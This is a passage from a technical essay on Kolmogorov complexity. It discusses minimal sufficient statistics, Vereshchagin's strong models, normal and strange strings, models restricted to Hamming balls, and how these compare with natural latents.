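A minimal sufficient statistic at a steep drop is therefore either too small for the theory to measure or made up of halting information. (Where the curve approaches the sufficiency line very gradually, the slack largely determines the statistic.) Vereshchagin and Shen illustrate the problem with digital copies of old, scratched sound recordings, where we would want the statistic to contain the original performance and the index to contain the scratches. A real recording almost certainly contains very little halting information,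 so its minimal statistic is probably tiny and the index contains both the performance and the scratches. If two such recordings did have minimal statistics of the same large complexity, both statistics would contain the same information, even if the performances were different.

### Models that a total program can find

Vereshchagin proposed in a 2010 paper that a short total program, one that halts on every input, must compute the model from the data, because some minimal sufficient statistics looked wrong even as descriptions of a single string. Suppose y is an antistochastic string of 200,000 bits with complexity 100,000, and x is y followed by 100,000 random bits. The set A of all 300,000-bit strings that begin with y is a natural model. Let B be A together with every 300,000-bit string of complexity below 100,000. B is at most about twice the size of A, and it still takes about 100,000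 bits to describe, since the halting information needed to compute y is also enough to find the added strings. Both A and B are minimal sufficient statistics of x.

Removing m bits of pure noise from a string should lower its structure function by m bits and otherwise leave it unchanged, up to the point where only noise remained to be described. Vereshchagin therefore treats each model as data and examines its structure function. A's is as expected, but B's is too high. With a budget of 50,000 bits, the smallest set containing A has a log-size of about 150,000, while the smallest set containing B has a log-size of at least about 200,000.

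Let CT(A|x) be the length of the shortest total program that produces A from x. A model A is *α-strong* if CT(A|x) ≤ α. If short total programs convert two strings into each other, the strings have nearly the same structure function, because a total program halts on every member of a model, so applying it to the whole model yields a complete set. Vereshchagin proves that if a model of x is both strong and sufficient, its structure function is the curve that removing the noise from x should give.

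The requirement also excludes some standard descriptions. Milovanov proved this for strings x of 4k bits, made of an antistochastic string of 2k bits and complexity k followed by 2k random bits. The set of all strings with the same first half as x is a strong model. A standard description with about the same complexity and size as this set cannot be strong, because any program that computes it from x and halts on every input must be at least some fixed fraction of k bits long.

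Strength does not remove the halting information, however. The theorem about minimal models also covers strong ones, so a short program can still compute such a model from N_i, though that program need not halt on other inputs. But strong models call for a stricter standard of having the same information, under which the program that translates between two models must always halt. Models that are equivalent without this requirement can be far apart with it, so strong minimal models of unrelated strings may well differ under the stricter standard.

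Strong models are also not always available. Vereshchagin and Shen call a string *normal* if its strong models do about as well as all its models at every budget, and *strange* otherwise. Every possible curve belongs to some normal string, with an error of order √(n log n), or several thousand bits for a million-bit string. But one strange string of 900,000 bits has a complexity of 600,000 and a sufficient statistic of 300,000 bits. No strong model much simpler than this string gives a description shorter than a plain copy, even if the program that finds the model may have up to 300,000 bits. Some sets consist almost entirely of strange strings, so a random draw from such a set will probably be strange. These sets hold halting information, which makes them unusual sources.

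Results in the 2016 survey answer two of the three questions at the end of Vereshchagin's 2010 paper. One is whether a short program that always halts can compute a strong minimal sufficient statistic from any other strong sufficient statistic. It can, even if the other statistic isn't strong. Someone who has removed some of the noise from x can therefore remove the rest without going back to x. The other is whether every string that has a minimal sufficient statistic has a strong one, and strange strings are counterexamples.

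The third question, still open in 2016, is whether two strong sufficient statistics with a small overlap can always be merged into a simpler one that short total programs can compute from either. For a random string of n bits, one model might fix the first half of the bits and another the middle half. The merged model would fix only the second quarter, which they have in common. The survey also covers statistics that are minimal only among strong statistics, as they must be for a strange string. It is unclear whether a short total program can compute such a statistic from every other strong sufficient statistic, or even from another that is minimal in the same sense.

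### Choosing the models in advance

Another fix is to allow only models from a chosen family, such as the Hamming balls used to remove noise from pictures. The theorem that short codes and good fit agree still holds if the family meets three conditions, as Hamming balls do. An algorithm must be able to list the family's sets, the family must contain the set of all n-bit strings for every n, and smaller sets in the family must be able to cover any larger one without too much overlap.

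With such a family, a string without a good model is no longer unusual. An error-correcting code is a set of strings, called codewords, any two of which differ in at least D positions. If fewer than D/2 bits of a codeword change, a decoder can recover it. Every string that close to a typical codeword is therefore about as complex as the codeword, and no ball with a radius below D/2 gives a simpler description. The set of all codewords may be a very simple and good model, but the family excludes it because it is not a ball.

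When models are restricted to balls, a model has to describe something that resembles the object, because a ball's centre is a particular string close to x. This restriction excludes blocks from the list of simple strings, which are not balls. The drawback is that someone must choose the family of models, and that choice determines which regularities can count as structure.

### Agreement about what?

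Two observers who find equally complex (δ, γ)-minimal models of the same string can compute each other's models, much as two observers with natural latents for the same variables can. This agreement is evidence about the object they studied only if a different object would have led to different models. Natural latents meet this condition. In the bar example, two glasses of vodka have the vodka recipe as their latent, and two glasses of beer would have a different one. Large minimal sufficient statistics don't meet it, because the observers could compute each other's models even if they had studied unrelated strings.

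Much of the difference comes from redundancy, the requirement that a natural latent between strings be nearly computable from each record alone. The latent therefore can't contain much more halting information than any single record does, and ordinary records contain almost none. Their natural latent can still be large, like the 1,000-bit recipe, but their minimal sufficient statistics can't be large.

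The two theories give the same answer for some unusual records. If we cut an antistochastic string of 2k bits and complexity k in half, either half determines the whole string. The whole string then satisfies the mediation and redundancy conditions, so it is the natural latent between its halves. It also contains the same information as N_k.
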